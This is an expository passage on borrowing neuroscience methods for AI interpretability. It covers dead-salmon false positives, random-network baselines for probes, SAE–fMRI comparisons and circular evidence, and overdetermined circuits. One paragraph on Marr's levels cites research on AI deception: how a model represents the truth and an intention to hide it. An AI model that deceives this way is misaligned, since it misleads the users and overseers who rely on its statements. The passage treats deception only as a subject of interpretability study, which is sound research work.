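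Sixteen of 8,064 voxels responded significantly to the photographs, including a cluster inside the fish's brain cavity. At the probability threshold of 0.001, one would expect about eight false positives, or about 130 in a typical human scan of 130,000 voxels. False positives can also clump together because the standard processing blurs neighbouring voxels, and a clump looks more like a brain area than scattered dots do. When the researchers corrected for the number of tests, no active voxels remained, even at a much looser threshold. Many studies published at the time made no such correction. Science News' *Trawling the brain* quoted the neuroscientist Nancy Kanwisher as calling it a "dirty little secret" that many findings in her field were unlikely to replicate.

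*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a similar experiment on the language model BERT. The researchers replaced all its weights with random numbers, which erased everything it had learned. They then gave it 300 sentences from film reviews and looked for activity related to whether a review was positive. Without a correction, they found several significant correlations, and a probe predicted this better than chance.

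Correcting for many tests would remove the weak correlations but not the probe's success, since random layers pass on real information from the words. The paper therefore recommends comparing a trained network with many random ones. If *B* is the number of random networks and *m* is how many of them score at least as well as the trained one, then

$$p=\frac{1+m}{B+1}$$

If seven of 100 random networks match the trained one, *p* is 8/101, or about 0.08, which is above the usual threshold of 0.05. With only 20 random networks, *p* falls below 0.05 if none of them matches.

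The researchers used 100 random networks as a baseline for each of three probing tasks. Every layer of the trained BERT predicted a review's sentiment much better than guessing, but none did reliably better than the random networks. Only the middle layers reliably beat the random networks at predicting parts of speech. The third task was to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names, using Pythia-160M. The vectors for the names alone accounted for about 45 per cent of the variation. Passing them through random layers reduced this to about 38 per cent by the last layer, whereas the trained model's final layers did clearly better than the random ones.

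A layer that fails the test may still contain the information, because the test checks whether training added anything. Much of what a probe detects about parts of speech is already available in the word vectors. The test is therefore the right one for claims that the network computes the property.

### Circular support between brain data and models

Such tests are especially important when researchers use brain data to justify a tool and then use the tool's results to interpret brain data. The argument can then become circular and look well supported without any independent evidence. A study that applies SAEs to vision models and fMRI shows how this can happen, although it also contains independent evidence.

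Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Bridge The Deep Learning Model and The Brain*, used brain scans of eight people who each viewed up to 10,000 photographs. They trained SAEs on every layer of six vision models, showed the models the same photographs, and looked for the atom whose activity best matched each voxel's response. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation, the best match between any atom and any voxel was 0.76. The average over all voxels ranged from 0.20 to 0.29 across the eight people.

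An average correlation of 0.2 to 0.3 means that an atom accounts for roughly 4 to 9 per cent of the variation in a typical voxel. fMRI responses are noisy, and even separate models trained to predict them reached an average of only 0.34. The correlation is too high to result only from choosing the best of many atoms, so the atoms and voxels do respond to some of the same things in the pictures. Five of the six models together had over 700,000 atoms, but if these were unrelated to a voxel, the best of them would reach a correlation of only about 0.05 over 9,000 photographs.

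Mao and colleagues go further in four steps.

1. They take SAE atoms to capture what the model does, as earlier work on SAEs had suggested.
2. They interpret the match with voxels as a sign that model and brain share a representational structure.
3. They use the brain as a "functional template", displaying the atoms' activity on a map of the cortex. From this they conclude that one model turns simple visual information into abstract information and later reconstructs the simple kind.
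4. They suggest using the same matches to find out what the voxels do.

The match can't support the first step, that the atoms are the model's own parts. Any direction in a model's activation space that becomes more active for pictures of faces will resemble a voxel in a face area, whether or not the model uses that direction as a part. The main comparisons also leave out the models' own units and networks with random weights, either of which might match the voxels about as well. Longon and colleagues found that SAE coefficients typically resemble brain activity more than the units' own outputs do. This is a better reason to use SAEs for this purpose, but it doesn't show that the atoms are the model's own parts either.

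In another comparison, they trained a predictor of the voxel responses for each layer and treated its weights as the ground truth about what each voxel does. The atoms they had matched to the voxels had a partly similar structure, with average scores between 0.19 and 0.50 for the six models. But both the predictor and the matching related the same layer's activity to the same voxels' responses, so one would expect some resemblance even if neither revealed the voxels' function.

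Other results are more independent, because they can be compared with decades of separate experiments that identified regions of cortex responding to faces, bodies, places, words and food. The atoms that best matched those regions were most active for pictures of the corresponding things. In all the models, earlier layers resembled early visual areas and later layers resembled higher ones, which broadly agrees with results from methods that don't use SAEs. These findings support the view that the models and the visual cortex respond to similar things, but it is still unknown whether they compute those responses in similar ways. Mao and colleagues also acknowledge that they didn't test how the SAEs' size or training affected the results.

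### What it takes to call something a mechanism

A structure that holds up in comparison with random networks and is supported by independent evidence may still not explain what the network does. Hu and colleagues propose principles for getting from a finding to a mechanism, and three of them concern gaps that people often overlook.

**Decodable and used.** Information that an experimenter can decode from a system isn't always information that the system uses, as the decoding of object categories from human vision illustrated. In language models, how accurately a probe reads a linguistic property doesn't necessarily indicate how important that property is for the model's behaviour. In the four-unit network with mixed weights, for example, an experimenter can read both colour and shape from the activity, but if the next layer only adds up units 1 and 2, it uses colour and ignores shape. The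 experimenter could discover this by removing the colour or shape information and recording what changes downstream.

**Causal relevance and causal role.** The zebra finches that recovered their song after a permanent lesion showed that a part can matter without doing what its removal suggests. For networks, Vilas and colleagues cite research on factual recall in GPT models. Interventions had located factual information in the middle MLP layers, but this turned out not to mean that editing those layers would be a good way to change a fact. To establish a part's role, researchers have to name the operation it performs and predict something that other roles would not explain. Gao and colleagues did this when they used the averaging in their bracket circuit to predict that the model would close long lists incorrectly.

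Knowing the role of each part may not be enough to show how the parts depend on one another. While a mouse waits to make a movement, activity in the front of its motor cortex, in both halves of the brain, predicts the movement. Each half might maintain this activity alone, both might maintain it redundantly, or each might need the other. In 2016 Nuo Li and colleagues briefly silenced one half. Its activity was disturbed but soon returned to its earlier course. When they silenced both halves, the activity didn't recover before the end of the waiting period. So either half can maintain the plan, and a connection between them lets one restore the other. This is close to Hebb's pattern completion, with the undisturbed half as the cue.

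*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a minimal network example of the same problem. Two units, A and B, each copy an input that is either 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if at least one of them is 1. Removing either unit alone leaves the output unchanged. Someone searching for the smallest circuit that does the task will therefore find A alone or B alone, with no reason to prefer either. Philosophers call this overdetermination, because each cause would be enough by itself.

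A different intervention shows which circuit is correct. If the input is 0 and the researcher sets A to 1, the output becomes 1, but the circuit with B alone wrongly predicts 0. Setting B to 1 likewise rules out the circuit with A alone. Only the circuit with both units predicts the output correctly every time. Unlike the halves of the mouse's brain, however, A never restores B, so this is redundancy, not completion. In a large network, the backup may also operate for only some inputs, in which case researchers can't know in advance which intervention will expose it.

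Hu and colleagues' other principles concern the choice of what to measure and explain. Results can depend on how they are measured, so the measurement is part of the evidence. The unit, feature or circuit a researcher starts with is itself a hypothesis. In monkeys' prefrontal cortex, for example, task details can be read from the population even when the individually selective neurons are left out. Researchers should also check what stays the same when conditions change. In language models, the algorithm a circuit carries out can remain fairly constant during training even as different components take over its steps. In that case, the algorithm is the better thing to explain.

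### The case for borrowing

Most of these warnings also come from neuroscience, where researchers learned to correct for multiple tests, to distrust lesions, and to distinguish what can be decoded from what the brain uses before interpretability researchers faced the same problems. Vilas and colleagues argue that this experience is what neuroscience has to offer. For example, scientists had long known which parts of the brain help process speech, but they understood those parts much better once someone had proposed the steps of the computation. Efforts to map every connection in the brain have explained less about cognition than their supporters hoped, and interpretability researchers could save time by learning from them.

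Neuroscience has also supplied a way to organise questions. He et al. recommend the three levels of analysis associated with the vision scientist David Marr. At the level of computation, for example, a cash register adds prices. At the level of the algorithm, it might add decimal digits from right to left and carry the ones. At the level of implementation, it might use gears or silicon. He et al. apply the scheme to deception by AI systems. The first level concerns what counts as lying for a model and when it happens, the second concerns how the model represents both the truth and the intention to hide it, and the third concerns which parts do this. They find that interpretability research has concentrated on the third level and neglected the first. Identifying a model's components doesn't settle what should count as deception, which is a first-level question.

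Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024), in *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, propose a more ambitious "virtuous cycle" in which researchers use neuroscience methods to study the internals of AI systems, then apply interpretability methods to the brain. This resembles the circular support described above, but researchers can avoid that mistake by first testing the methods on networks through exact intervention, which provides evidence that doesn't depend on brain data. The paper reviews proposals that range well beyond interpretability and describes many of them as embryonic.

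Olah's argument is about how artificial networks differ from brains. A neuroscientist records from a small fraction of the cells and usually doesn't know their connections. Someone studying an artificial network has every weight, can record every unit for any input, and can change any of them exactly. This is a strong reason to expect faster progress than in neuroscience. Researchers also have less need for the analogy as evidence, because they can test a network for assemblies directly instead of inferring them from the brain. They can also build hundreds of random versions of a network for comparison, which nobody can do with a mouse's brain.

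But full access to a system doesn't guarantee understanding it. Jonas and Kording knew their chip's complete wiring and the state of every transistor, and could remove any transistor they chose, yet they learned little from the standard analyses about how the chip processed information. A transformer has millions of times as many weights as the chip had transistors, and no engineer can say what the correct explanation of how it works is. The advantage Olah describes helps researchers who use it to test rival explanations much more than those who only collect more data.

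### Checks for a borrowed concept

- **State which claim about the brain you are borrowing.** "Cortical neurons form groups that part of the group can activate" is specific enough to assess. "The brain uses assemblies" is not.
- **Rewrite the argument without the shared word.** Replace "neuron", "circuit" or "superposition" with its definition in each field, and see whether the conclusion still follows.
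- **Name the cause.** Say what produces the structure in the brain and whether the same thing operates in the network.
- **Run the method where you know the answer.** Include a system that has the structure and one that lacks it, such as a copy of the network with random weights.
- **Intervene to separate rival explanations.** Choose a change for which they predict different results, and record the other parts as well as the output.
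- **Trace where the support comes from.** If brain data justified the tool, use something other than the same brain data to test what it finds.
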